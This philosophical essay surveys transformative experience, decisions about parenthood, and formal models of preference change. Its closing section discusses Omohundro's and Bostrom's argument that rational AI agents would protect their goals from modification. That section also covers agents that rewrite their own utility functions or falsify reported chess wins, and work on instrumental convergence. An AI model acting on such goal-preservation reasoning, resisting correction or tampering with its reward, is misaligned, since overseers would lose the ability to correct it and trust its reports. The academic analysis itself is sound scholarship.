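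Edna Ullmann-Margalit described this problem in her essay "Big Decisions" (2006). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains, she was concerned with choices that change a person's core beliefs and desires and are hard or impossible to undo. She doubted that anyone could make such a choice rationally, in the sense of picking the best option, but thought people could make it reasonably by moving in small steps and keeping a way out. For example, a couple might live together before they marry, though Strohmaier and Messerli point out that nobody can try out having a child in this way.

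### Durian and parenthood

According to L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), a new experience can teach you what something is like when you couldn't have found out any other way, and it can also change your core preferences. Paul's example of the first is tasting durian, a fruit some people love and others can't stand. You can read in the book that durian smells like dead rats, but that won't tell you how it tastes or whether you will like it. Paul thinks becoming a parent does both.

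Someone can discover that she loves durian without changing her terminal values. She wanted things that taste good to her all along, and she has learned that durian is one of them. This explanation fits less well for a man who cared most about his career until his daughter was born and now cares most about her. He wants her to do well even if his own life goes worse as a result, and it is hard to name an earlier desire that this would serve.

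Suppose Leah is deciding whether to have a child. Paul's argument about not knowing what it is like runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, Leah has to compare the value of a life with a child and a life without one.
2. Much of that value depends on what each life would be like for her.
3. She can assess this only by imagining the life from the inside, and she can do that only if she has had an experience of the same kind.
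4. She has never had an experience of the same kind as being a parent.
5. So she can't assign a value to parenthood, and she can't choose rationally by comparing values.

The argument about altered preferences is different:

1. Having a child would probably change some of Leah's core preferences.
2. The option that is best by her present preferences may not be best by her later ones.
3. Standard decision theory has no rule about which of the two sets she should use.
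4. So she could know exactly what parenthood would be like and still not know how to choose.

Elizabeth Harman objected to the claim that people can't know what parenthood is like before they have a child. She argued that someone who has looked after a much younger brother or sister already has some evidence. Paul answered that such a person may have had the relevant experience earlier, in which case becoming a parent isn't transformative for her. But having her own child might still change her priorities, so the argument about altered preferences would still apply.

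Other critics doubt that what an experience is like matters as much as Paul supposes. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a model by Reuter and Messerli in which a prospective parent gives a weight of 0.4 to whether her partner wants a child, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood is like. Her partner is wholly in favour, and money counts equally for both options. Even if the experience counts entirely against having a child, parenthood scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 and childlessness scores 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. So she can choose without knowing what parenthood would be like. This reasoning works only because the model caps each consideration at 1. Before the model appeared, Paul had argued that an unknown experience could be so wonderful or so awful that it outweighs everything else, but Strohmaier and Messerli report that she seems to accept the model. In a later criticism, Chituc and colleagues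 argue that people in surveys give the experience a low weight because it is hard to evaluate, even though they care about it.

Paul's own solution is for Leah to ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become, whether or not she would enjoy it. Villiger (2024) reports in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that few philosophers accepted this solution. If an unknown experience can swamp every other value, it is unclear why it couldn't swamp the value of discovery too. The solution also doesn't help someone choosing between two transformative options, such as parenthood and going to war, because she would make a discovery either way.

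### Asking people who already know

Leah could also ask parents, who can tell her how much they value parenthood even if they can't convey what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, so it would be rational to look inside.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, shows how to make such a choice with numbers. Suppose that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If Leah has no reason to think she is unusual, her expected utility for parenthood is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. If childlessness is worth 0 to her, staying childless is narrowly the better choice.

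Paul replied that such a choice would not be authentic, because Leah would not be making it from her own point of view, and that she would face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew answered that Leah is using other parents' reports as evidence about her own utilities, much as a patient might read how often a drug makes people sick, rather than letting those parents decide what she should value. This seems right, at least as a defence of her rationality, though it may still feel odd to choose a family this way.

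A more practical difficulty is knowing whose reports to use. In an example based on Sarah Moss's work, half the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one should ignore the 50% figure. Leah may not know which of her own traits make a similar difference, and Moss concludes that people in her position often don't even know the probabilities. But Leah still has to choose, and she is better off with rough statistics than with none.

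Mathony and Messerli's meta-analysis, which Strohmaier and Messerli cite, found that people mispredicted their future happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for ordinary ones. This is some evidence against Paul's claim that imagination fails particularly for transformative experiences, although predicting how happy you will be is easier than knowing what your life will be like.

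Testimony can't solve the problem of altered preferences. Paul's book opens with the choice of whether to become a vampire. Suppose every vampire told you they would never go back. That would be good evidence that you would be glad you had changed, but they would be judging by vampires' tastes, and you would still have to decide whether those tastes should count.

One way to avoid this problem is to deny that values change. New parents sometimes say that holding their baby taught them how important family is. Pettigrew attributes to Ralph Wedgwood the view that we should take such remarks almost literally, because people's desires follow their beliefs about what is objectively valuable. On this view, the parents have changed their minds about what is good, and Leah can treat their testimony as evidence. Pettigrew finds this implausibly strong because it would require a fact about exactly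 how much better or worse family life is than a career, regardless of what anyone cares about.

### Learning to love music

Suppose a student takes a course on string quartets. They bore her, but she suspects she is missing something and wants to come to love them. She can't act on a love of the music because she doesn't have it yet. She also wants more than an easy grade or a friend's admiration, since she wouldn't be content to get either and stay bored.

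The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) calls this kind of effort aspiration. On her account, an aspirant acts on proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons directed at a good she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of. In the first week, the student could perhaps say only that people she respects hear something in this music. By the tenth, she might point out how the cello takes over the tune and darkens it, and say that this was the kind of thing she had hoped to hear.

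A student learning to value music seems to face a dilemma. Reasons that come from her old values can't support valuing music for its own sake, and she doesn't yet have the reasons that depend on loving it. Callard answers that she can act on a reason before she fully understands it. If Callard is right, the student can come to value music for reasons, rather than the change just happening to her.

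A simpler explanation, that the student has a second-order desire to want to listen to quartets, seems incomplete. Such a desire, like that of a smoker at a clinic who wants to lose her craving, would explain why she enrolled and why she keeps going when she is bored. But she would probably refuse a pill that made her crave quartets overnight without changing how they sound to her. The pill would satisfy a bare second-order desire, but she doesn't want to crave something that still seems dull.

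One could reply that she wants to love the music for what is good in it. That would explain why she refuses the pill, but her second-order desire would then refer to reasons she can't yet state, which is close to Callard's view. So a second-order desire can explain the student's effort, but it explains her refusal only if we add something like a partly grasped reason.

A Humean could also say that a student who comes to love quartets always wanted to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating, and has found an instance of it. This may be true of some students. But if she would still love quartets after losing that general desire, she has gained a new terminal value. A reason that someone only partly grasps may also turn out to be a bad one. A recruit to a sect might also say that she vaguely senses something valuable in it and expects to see it clearly later.

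Callard thinks parenthood is often more like the music course than Paul's argument suggests, because many people think and read about it for years before they decide. But many changes involve no aspiration. In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2019) point out that illness, war and bereavement can change people who never chose them, and that everyday experiences can add up to an equally large change.

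### Averaging over present and future selves

Leah may know how parenthood would change her and still not know which preferences to base her decision on. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss three responses. Yoaav Isaacs thinks she should use only the preferences she has now. Ullmann-Margalit suggested that she ask which preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. Leah might now be glad that she prefers childlessness, and later be just as glad that she prefers being a parent.

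Pettigrew, who had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, proposed the remaining answer. He treats a person as a group of her past, present and future selves, with her present self deciding for the group. She should give each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the option with the highest weighted average utility.

Suppose Leah's present and future selves assign these utilities, and leave her past selves out for now:

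| Option | Present self | Future self, if she takes this option |
|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | 2 | 12 |
| Childlessness | 8 | 8 |

Let w be the weight of the future self, so that the present self has a weight of 1 − w. Then:

parenthood = (1 − w) × 2 + w × 12 = 2 + 10w

childlessness = (1 − w) × 8 + w × 8 = 8

Parenthood scores higher only if 2 + 10w is more than 8, so w, the future self's weight, must be more than 0.6. If both selves have equal weight, parenthood scores 7 and Leah should stay childless. If the future self has a weight of 0.7, parenthood scores 9 and she should have the child.

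The table omits what a future parent would think of childlessness because Pettigrew counts only how the selves in a given life value that life. If Leah stays childless, she never becomes the parent who would be appalled by that life.

He also assumes the rise from 2 to 12, which a model of how preferences shift would have to explain. But Leah can allow for her uncertainty about it. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a finding that about a fifth of parents regret having children. If Leah thinks there is a one in five chance that she would still value parenthood at only 2, its expected value falls to 2 + 8w, and the future self needs a weight of more than 0.75.

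A defender of Isaacs's view could say that averaging counts the future parent twice. Leah presumably cares now about whether she will be happy later, so her present utility of 2 may already reflect that. Pettigrew agrees that this would be true if utilities only summarized a person's preferences between options. But he thinks they measure how strongly each self wants something, and Leah can want parenthood very little now and still owe some consideration to the person she will become.

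Paul objected that this treats Leah's future self like another person. Pettigrew wouldn't deny the resemblance, since he says a person's duty to her other selves is similar to a moral duty. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether prudence is a different kind of concern from fairness.

### Whether the numbers are comparable

The calculation also assumes that the future parent's 12 is on the same scale as the present self's 2 and 8. The choice of scale for a person's utilities is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Halving all of the future parent's utilities would represent her preferences just as well, but parenthood would then be worth 6 to her, and no weighted average of 2 and 6 exceeds 8.

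Pettigrew usually measures utility by the risks people will take. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0. If someone is indifferent between getting a third outcome for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third is worth 7.5. This gives each self its own scale, but no scale that all the selves share. One could set every self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but then a man who imagined ever worse nightmares would count as valuing lemon ice cream more, just because it was now further from his worst outcome.

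Another approach is to look for a preference that hasn't changed. Perhaps Leah will always prefer chocolate to vanilla by the same amount. This would fix the size of the units on both scales, but not the zero point. If we added 5 to all the future parent's utilities, the gap between the two flavours would stay the same, but parenthood would be worth 17 and would win at any weight above 0.4.

Pettigrew tries to scale the selves' utility functions to one another using what he calls the matching intervals solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether it succeeds is an open question. Strohmaier and Messerli think comparisons should be easier within one life than between people, because a person's selves resemble each other. But they add that people often misremember how they valued past experiences, and Leah has to make her comparison before she has changed.

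Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, raises a further problem with measuring utility by gambles. A mountaineer wouldn't value a climb in the same way without the danger. A teacher may be proud that she still cares about her students, partly because she could have become as jaded as her colleagues. If the risk is part of what makes an outcome valuable, we can't measure its value by asking what gamble someone would accept in place of getting it for certain. Pettigrew admits that the method sometimes gives wrong results, as thermometers do, but Randell argues that we should expect this for transformative choices in particular.

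### Who sets the weights

Even with a shared scale, Leah's decision depends on whether she gives her future self a weight above 0.6, and Pettigrew doesn't think rationality determines that weight. He holds that she must give her future selves some weight because her choice affects them. She may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. Suppose that ten years ago she saved hard for a family, and valued parenthood at 9 and childlessness at 4. If that past self has a weight of 0.1, parenthood scores higher overall once her future self's weight is above 0.49.

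Pettigrew also thinks that a self should get more weight the more memories, beliefs and values it shares with the present one. This weakens the case for parenthood, because the more it would change Leah's values, the less weight her future self as a parent gets.

He concedes that these principles leave so much room that either choice could be rational for Leah. That may be the right result for a decision about children, but it means the method won't settle her choice. She can still use it to see what her choice depends on. If she finds it absurd to give the parent she might become more say than her present self, she has a reason to stay childless.

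### Values that are easy to satisfy

Averaging might also favor choices that lead people to want less. Suppose Leah could join a retreat whose residents come to care about little except quiet and a tidy room, and always get both. She now values life there at 1 and her present life at 8, but as a resident she would value the retreat at 12. Averaging favors the retreat if the resident's valuation gets a weight of more than 7/11, or about 0.64.

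Pettigrew raised a similar worry about a rival theory, in which each moment of a life is evaluated only by the values the person has then. He asked what it would mean to value something if you would abandon it whenever other values promised more satisfaction. His own theory also counts Leah's present values, and it gives less weight to a resident who shares few of them. If that weight is 0.3, the retreat scores only 4.3.

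This makes the problem less serious but doesn't remove it. If the resident valued the retreat at 30, it would come to 9.7 at the same weight, and Leah should go. But Pettigrew's utilities measure how strongly someone wants an outcome, so the resident can't reach 30 just by wanting things that are easy to get. A resident who mildly likes a tidy room and always has one might value her life at only 3. The theory would recommend the retreat only if Leah would come to want its quiet life very strongly, and then going would less obviously be a mistake.

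## Formal models of value revision

Pettigrew's method starts from how much each of Leah's selves would value each option. It doesn't explain how a change in one of her preferences would spread to the others. If she came to care less about her career, for example, she might also have to rethink where she lives. Logicians and decision theorists have built several models of this process. Unlike Stigler and Becker's account, these models all allow preferences to change without new information.

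### Three restaurants

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, describes a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the Afghan and Chinese menus, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. She hasn't been back to the Bangladeshi restaurant, but she can't keep both of her earlier preferences about it, because by transitivity they would commit her to preferring Afghan to Chinese.

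Leaving ties aside, three rankings fit her new preference:

| New ranking | Old comparisons it reverses |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a preference logic for such cases. He modelled it on AGM, a theory of how people should revise their beliefs, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Its main rule is to change as little as possible. That rule eliminates the third ranking but leaves a tie between the other two.

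Strohmaier and Messerli explain that Hansson breaks ties by letting an experience "loosen" some options, so that preferences about them change first. Suppose the Chinese food was much better than the diner expected, and the Afghan food was as good as ever. Her experience then loosens only the Chinese restaurant, so she should keep her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi. This puts the Chinese restaurant first and the Bangladeshi one last.

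Hansson called taking on a new preference "revision" and dropping one without acquiring its opposite "contraction". Even if the diner only stopped preferring Afghan to Chinese, she would still have to give up one of the two preferences that together imply it. *Minimal preference change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan, 2013) gives a fast algorithm for dropping a single preference with as little loss as possible. Hansson's other two operations are addition, when a new option such as an Ethiopian restaurant appears, and subtraction, when an option disappears.

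Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Changing them takes effort, especially with appetites and addictions, which may persist after someone has decided to give them up. Old preferences also preserve the results of past thinking, even if the person has forgotten her reasons. And someone who kept changing her preferences unnecessarily would find it hard to carry out long-term plans or keep a stable sense of who she is.

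But the rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have Pakistani chefs and serve similar food. Then whatever made the diner prefer the Chinese restaurant to one of them is probably a reason to prefer it to the other. She should adopt the third ranking, even though it reverses the most comparisons. Grüne-Yanoff admits that Hansson's model doesn't easily accommodate reasons like this.

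### Which preferences to give up

Counting comparisons also gives them all equal weight. In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) instead rank the comparisons by importance. They adapted the idea from Sen, who ranked whole orderings rather than the single comparisons within one.

The procedure starts with the new preference and keeps every old comparison that isn't part of a conflict with it. It then goes through the remaining comparisons from most to least important, restoring each one unless that would create a cycle.

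The diner's contested comparisons are Afghan over Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi over Chinese. If the first matters more to her, she ends up ranking Chinese first, then Afghan, then Bangladeshi. If the second matters more, she ends up ranking Bangladeshi first, then Chinese, then Afghan. If they matter equally, she gives up both and no longer has a view on how the Bangladeshi restaurant compares with the other two. A Danish restaurant that she had always liked least would stay last in all three cases, because it plays no part in the conflict.

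Haret and Wallner also prove a result in the other direction. If a revision method builds its result only from the new preference and the old explicit comparisons, keeps whatever is uncontested, and chooses consistently from one revision to the next, then it works as if a ranking of comparisons guided it. An observer could therefore infer which preferences matter most to someone from the ones she gives up. The proof applies only if further new preferences don't stop her from keeping together old comparisons that she could otherwise have kept.

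This is only a coherence requirement, so a person could satisfy it by consistently giving up the preferences she has most reason to keep.

### Bradley's generalised conditioning

Bradley's model gives every proposition a probability and a desirability, as Jeffrey's theory does. Unlike a ranking, it therefore shows how much more someone prefers one option to another, and what she should prefer when she is unsure of the facts. Bradley calls his rule for updating these probabilities and desirabilities generalised conditioning.

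Suppose a canteen makes its stew with meat on half of all days and with beans on the other half. A woman knows this, and knows that she is more likely to eat the stew when it smells of meat. Given that she eats it today, she thinks it is 80% likely to contain meat. Let β be "I eat the stew", α1 "an animal suffered for it" and α2 "no animal suffered for it". Exactly one of α1 and α2 is true, so they form a partition.

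Bradley's rule consists of two equations:

Q(β) = the sum, over each αi, of P(β|αi) × Q(αi)

W(β) = the sum, over each αi, of [V(β|αi) + W(αi)] × Q(αi|β)

P and Q are the agent's old and new degrees of belief, and V and W are her old and new desirabilities. P(β|αi) is how likely she used to think β was, supposing αi is true, and Q(αi|β) is how likely she now thinks αi is, supposing β is true. V(β|αi) is how much more desirable she found β and αi together than αi alone. Bradley argues in *Conditional desirability* that such a conditional attitude is part of what she wants now, not a forecast of what she would want if she learned that αi was true.

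The first equation updates beliefs. This woman's beliefs don't change, so Q equals P and the equation returns her old probability of eating the stew.

At first she doesn't care whether animals suffer, so V(α1) and V(α2) are both 0. She also enjoys the stew as much with meat as with beans, so V(β|α1) and V(β|α2) are both 2. Eating the stew is therefore worth:

V(β) = (2 + 0) × 0.8 + (2 + 0) × 0.2 = 2

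Then she has a change of heart, and the desirability of α1 falls to −6. This raises α2 to +6. She already knows that one of the two propositions is true, so that is no news to her and has a desirability of 0. As the two are equally likely, their desirabilities have to average 0. The +6 doesn't mean that she has acquired a passion for beans, only that α2 is now 12 better than α1. The second equation gives:

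W(β) = (2 − 6) × 0.8 + (2 + 6) × 0.2 = −3.2 + 1.6 = −1.6

The stew's value has fallen from 2 to −1.6, though her beliefs have not changed. If the cook tells her that today's stew contains only beans, α2 becomes certain and its desirability returns to 0, so the stew is worth 2 + 0 = 2 again. The same rule handles changes in both desires and beliefs.

Bradley uses a separate device for undecided people, representing each as a group of avatars who disagree. The person has a preference only where all the avatars share it. If the priest can't decide between a monastery and a field hospital, some of his avatars prefer the monastery and others prefer the field hospital. The priest makes up his mind by losing the avatars on one side.

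### What the equations leave open

The fall to −1.6 is a little odd. Eating the stew still adds 2 whichever proposition is true, and any animal suffering has already happened. The stew became less desirable only because eating it would be bad news about how the cook made it.

Many people who give up meat object to eating it, not just to the suffering that came before. If the woman came to feel this way, V(β|α1) would fall, but Bradley's rule requires such conditional attitudes to stay fixed. To represent her new attitude, we would have to divide the possibilities more finely, for instance by distinguishing eating a meat stew from leaving it on the counter.

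Grüne-Yanoff reports a result of Bradley's that, for any change, some partition will work. The rule therefore doesn't exclude any change by itself. In the extreme case, we would have to supply the new desirability of every possibility, and the equation would only return the numbers we had put in.

The diner has this problem. The three restaurants are her partition, so she has to decide on their new desirabilities before she can apply the rule, and the rule can't determine which of the three rankings she should adopt. Grüne-Yanoff tried adding a measure of distance between old and new desirabilities, but the answer depends on the measure. If we count how many restaurants need a new number, the first two rankings are better than the third, because the diner can reach them by changing only one number, either lowering the Afghan restaurant's or raising the Chinese one's. If we add up how far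 the numbers move, all three rankings may be equal. For example, if the old desirabilities were 3, 2 and 1 and each new ranking uses the same three numbers, the total movement is 4 in every case.

Any rule of least change requires a decision about what to hold fixed. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) makes this decision explicit by treating some preferences as trusted "anchors". Suppose an agent learns that some event has occurred, and it anchors its preferences among guaranteed outcomes and its conditional preferences, such as which bet it would prefer supposing that it rains. Least change then allows only one result, the same as ordinary Bayesian updating. If the agent anchors certain unconditional preferences instead, the results can differ.

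This suggests that Hansson and Bradley disagree more about what to conserve than about whether to conserve it. Hansson keeps as many comparisons as possible, and Bradley keeps conditional attitudes. Neither choice is obviously right for every change in values. For example, a woman who stops eating meat may well want to revise her conditional attitudes first.

### When a property starts to matter

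Hansson and Bradley both take the first change as given and work out its consequences. Dietrich and List go one step further back. On their account, people form preferences by focusing on some properties of the options and ignoring others. The properties that motivate someone at a given time make up her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, ≥, which ranks combinations of properties and does not change. They define her preferences as follows:

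An agent in state M likes x at least as much as y if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}, where ≥ ranks sets of properties.

In one formal model, an agent's preferences can change when a property starts or stops motivating her. One example is a person who used to care whether food tasted rich and, after suffering from gallstones, cares only whether it is healthy.

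Suppose the woman in the canteen can have either meat stew or plain rice. The stew is tasty and an animal suffered for it, whereas neither is true of the rice. Her weighing relation ranks the possible combinations like this:

tasty > neither > tasty, with suffering > suffering only

A woman is choosing between a meat stew and rice. At first only taste motivates her, so the stew counts as tasty, the rice counts as neither tasty nor involving suffering, and she prefers the stew. After her change of heart, suffering motivates her too. The stew now counts as both tasty and involving suffering, so she prefers the rice. She knew all along where meat comes from, and she ranks the four combinations of taste and suffering just as she did before.

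The theory has many adjustable parts, but it still has testable consequences. Dietrich and List assume that a person is indifferent between options that share all the properties that motivate her. They also assume that if a new property starts to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it stays the same. They prove that, given a condition on which motivational states are possible, both assumptions hold exactly when a single weighing relation accounts for her preferences in every state. So if the woman's new concern for animals also reversed her preference between rice and lentils, and nothing else had started or stopped motivating her, the model would be wrong.

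To test this, we need to know which properties motivate her. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that the model contains no informative account of this. Suppose a man prefers coffee to tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. If we assumed that only the colour of the cup motivated him, we would predict the same choice. Swapping the cups would show which property motivates him only if the same property still motivated him afterwards. We could stipulate that the properties in M are the ones that give him his reasons, but then we couldn't use the model to explain what it is for something to be his reason.

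Strohmaier and Messerli object that the model doesn't allow the weighing relation to change. Suppose the woman cares about both taste and suffering, and comes to think that a really good stew is worth the suffering. The model can represent her as no longer moved by suffering, but not as still moved by it while giving it less weight. People seem to change in the second way, and it is hard to see what principle of rationality would forbid it.

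They also argue that the weighing relation is a preference relation, more fundamental than the preference for rice over stew. If so, the model describes no change in fundamental preferences. This view of value change seems too strict. Before her change of heart, the woman was disposed to mind suffering if it ever came to motivate her, but, like the young man who will be stingy in old age, she didn't have the value yet. By the ordinary standard for terminal values, she has gained one.

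### A good argument and a blow to the head

Suppose two women, Nora and Ruth, each give up the stew for rice. Nora read an argument that suffering matters in any species and agreed with it after a week's thought. Ruth hit her head on a cupboard door and woke up caring about animals. They have the same beliefs about the stew and the same new preferences.

In preference logic, the two cases are identical because the new preference is an input. Haret and Wallner deliberately leave out its source. Their procedure always accepts the new preference, even though rejecting it would be the smallest change, so Ruth has to give up any old preferences that conflict with it.

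Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* describes preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, which fits Nora much better than Ruth. But his equations have no term for judgement, so if α1 falls to −6 for both women, the stew falls to −1.6 for both. Checking whether Ruth's conditional attitudes had changed wouldn't reliably detect the injury either, because a blow to the head could leave them intact and a good argument could change them.

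Dietrich and List get closer to the source of the change. They could explain both women's new preference by saying that suffering now motivates them, but they leave it to psychology to explain why. They also show how to add a standard for which properties ought to motivate people. This would distinguish Nora from a colleague who chooses rice to impress her friends, but not from Ruth, because the same property motivates both women.

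Other models include a trigger for value change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Cohen and Axelrod's early model from 1984, in which agents change their preferences when the results of their actions surprise them. These agents produced more than agents with fixed preferences in a wide range of conditions.

Strohmaier and Messerli propose their own trigger for preference change. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who both prefer medicine to physics and both watch a patient die. The experience pulls each of them toward physics with an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to his preference for medicine is 6, so he switches to physics. Paris's commitment is 8, so she stays. If switching had also required Doyle to give up a second preference with a commitment of 2, his total commitment would have been 8 and he would have stayed too.

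Commitment in this sense differs from strength of desire. Most people would always rather have $1,010 in the bank than $1,000, although few would go to much trouble for the extra ten dollars. The model also explains why the same experience changes one person and not another, which the other three models don't address.

But intensity is a poor guide to whether a change is reasonable. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest approximating it by how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is, though they admit this is a simplification. By that measure, a week of torture is much more likely to change someone's values than Nora's week of quiet thought. That may be true as psychology, but as a standard of rationality it would make Nora's change less reasonable than one caused by torture.

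A defender could fairly compare all these models, as theories of consistency, to logic, which shows what follows from a premise but not whether anyone had a good reason to believe it. Still, the history of a preference could matter to Ruth when she finds out about her injury. By then she may have adjusted her other preferences to fit the new one, so the rule of least change will tend to protect it. On Grüne-Yanoff's version of the rule, she may keep it until her reasons against holding it are at least as good as her reasons for holding it. To decide whether a blow to the head is such a reason, she would need to know more than her ranking of the dishes, their desirabilities and the properties that move her.

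## Whether a rational agent would protect its present values

If the priest had known that his books would end his wish to serve God, perhaps he should have left them shut. A man who no longer wants to serve God will probably serve him less, which is a bad result by the values the priest had before he started reading. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, generalized this thought to artificial agents. He argued that almost all of them would protect their utility functions from modification, though he allowed for a few exceptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a similar argument about what he called final goals, which are terminal values under another name. It runs roughly as follows:

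1. A rational agent does whatever it expects to serve its present terminal values best.
2. How well the future serves those values depends partly on what the agent does later.
3. The agent will do more for those values later if it still has them.
4. So the agent has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

The agent has reason to keep its values because they will guide what it does, whether or not it is fond of them or afraid of change. The argument doesn't apply to derived preferences, which Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change routinely as it learns more. If the priest served God only to help people, he would want to know whether he could help them more by nursing.

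*Preference stability* gives the usual illustration. Someone offers Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, a pill that would make him want to kill. He knows what the pill does, and he refuses it because he expects that he would murder people if he took it. Promising him that he would enjoy the murders and never regret them wouldn't help, because he is judging the pill by what he wants now.

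*Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the less dramatic example of a robot that wants only to play chess. When someone tries to change its utility function so that it will play checkers too, the robot resists because the change would make it play less chess.

People don't guard everything they want for its own sake, though. In *To what degree do we have goals*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter would refuse to press a button that removed the desire for peace on earth, but would gladly press one that removed a desire for heroin. If heroin were all an addict cared about, then by this argument she should leave the button alone, since she would take less heroin after pressing it. She presses it because she also cares about her health and her children. So the argument has to apply to all of an agent's terminal values weighed together, and an agent can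 rationally give up one of them if doing so serves the others well enough.

### Which values judge the future

Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and can make 10 a day for 10 days. On the first day, it can guard this goal at a cost of 5 clips. If it doesn't, then from the second day it will pursue a different goal, which produces no clips but scores 20 a day by its own standard. Whether the agent should guard its goal depends on which goal we use to add up the results:

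| | Judged by its goal on day 1 | Judged by the goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the goal | 10 × 10 − 5 = 95 | 10 × 10 − 5 = 95 |
| Let it change | 10 | 10 + 9 × 20 = 190 |

Omohundro and Bostrom use the first column, as did the calculation in which the smoker preferred the preferences she already had. Pettigrew's averaging falls between the two columns because it gives some weight to what later selves will value. We can't determine from the arithmetic which column is right, and to use the second we must also assume that we can compare a point of the new goal with a paperclip.

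Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved how much depends on this choice. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses something to do in the world and also which utility function it will have at the next step, so it can rewrite its goals whenever it likes. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor γ, which is less than 1. They compared three ways of evaluating the future:

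| Agent | Whose goals score the future? | Whose choices does it predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have at each step | Its present self's |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Its present self's |
| Realistic | Its present ones | Those of the self it will become |

Suppose each of these agents plays chess by typing moves into a computer, and its utility function rewards winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1.

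The hedonistic agent will type the command. The new function scores every step 1, the maximum, so the agent's total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. If γ is 0.9, the total is 10. From then on, it doesn't matter to the agent whether it plays well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving so that it can keep scoring 1.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goals, because it expects to keep playing good chess whatever it does to them. It might therefore ruin itself by accident. In the paperclip example, it would expect to make 100 clips if it didn't guard its goal and 95 if it did, so it would prefer not to guard it and would end up with only 10.

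The realistic agent leaves the command alone because it foresees that its future self would have no reason to win. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. It may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, but it won't make changes that are harmful by its original standard. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal way of behaving involves no self-modification. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers every optimal way of behaving, but only in situations the agent will actually reach.

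The theorem is a precise version of the goal-preservation argument, rather than independent evidence for it. Everitt and colleagues say it is nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility functions. They also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its utility function does not depend on the modifications themselves. An agent that keeps its goal may still cheat in another way. The chess player could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

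Even the hedonistic agent may be protecting a terminal value. If all it ever wanted was to be satisfied by whatever standard it had at the time, and chess was only a means to this, then it would have the usual reason to keep its desire for satisfaction. Some agents may be like this, but Gandhi isn't, because he would refuse the pill no matter how satisfied he expected to be after taking it.

### How strong the reason is

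Even by the first column, guarding a goal isn't always worthwhile. In the example, guarding reduces output by 5 clips and prevents a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile only if the goal would otherwise have more than a 1 in 18 chance of changing. It also isn't worthwhile if the agent would still make 9.5 clips a day under the new goal, because it would then make 10 + 9 × 9.5 = 95.5 clips without guarding, compared with 95 with guarding. An agent that judges everything by its present values may therefore let them drift a little.

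Thorstad (2026) makes a related point about power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. So an agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. Similarly, the priest might have been able to keep his faith only by breaking with every friend who lent him books, and he might have thought that too much to give up.

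In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers whether, if we know nothing about what agents want, they are more likely to keep their desires than to change them. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we draw at random. Sia first decides whether to keep her desires and then chooses between outcomes A and B. If she changes her desires, she will choose B.

Suppose a rational agent cares only about A and B. There is a 50% chance that she now prefers A, in which case she wants to keep her desires so that she will choose A. Otherwise she prefers B, which she will get whether or not her desires change, so she doesn't mind changing them. She therefore sometimes has a reason to keep her desires and never has a reason to change them.

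Gallow then supposes that the agent cares about the change itself. If she keeps her desires, she can choose either A or B with her old desires. If she changes them, she can only have B with her new desires. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times in three.

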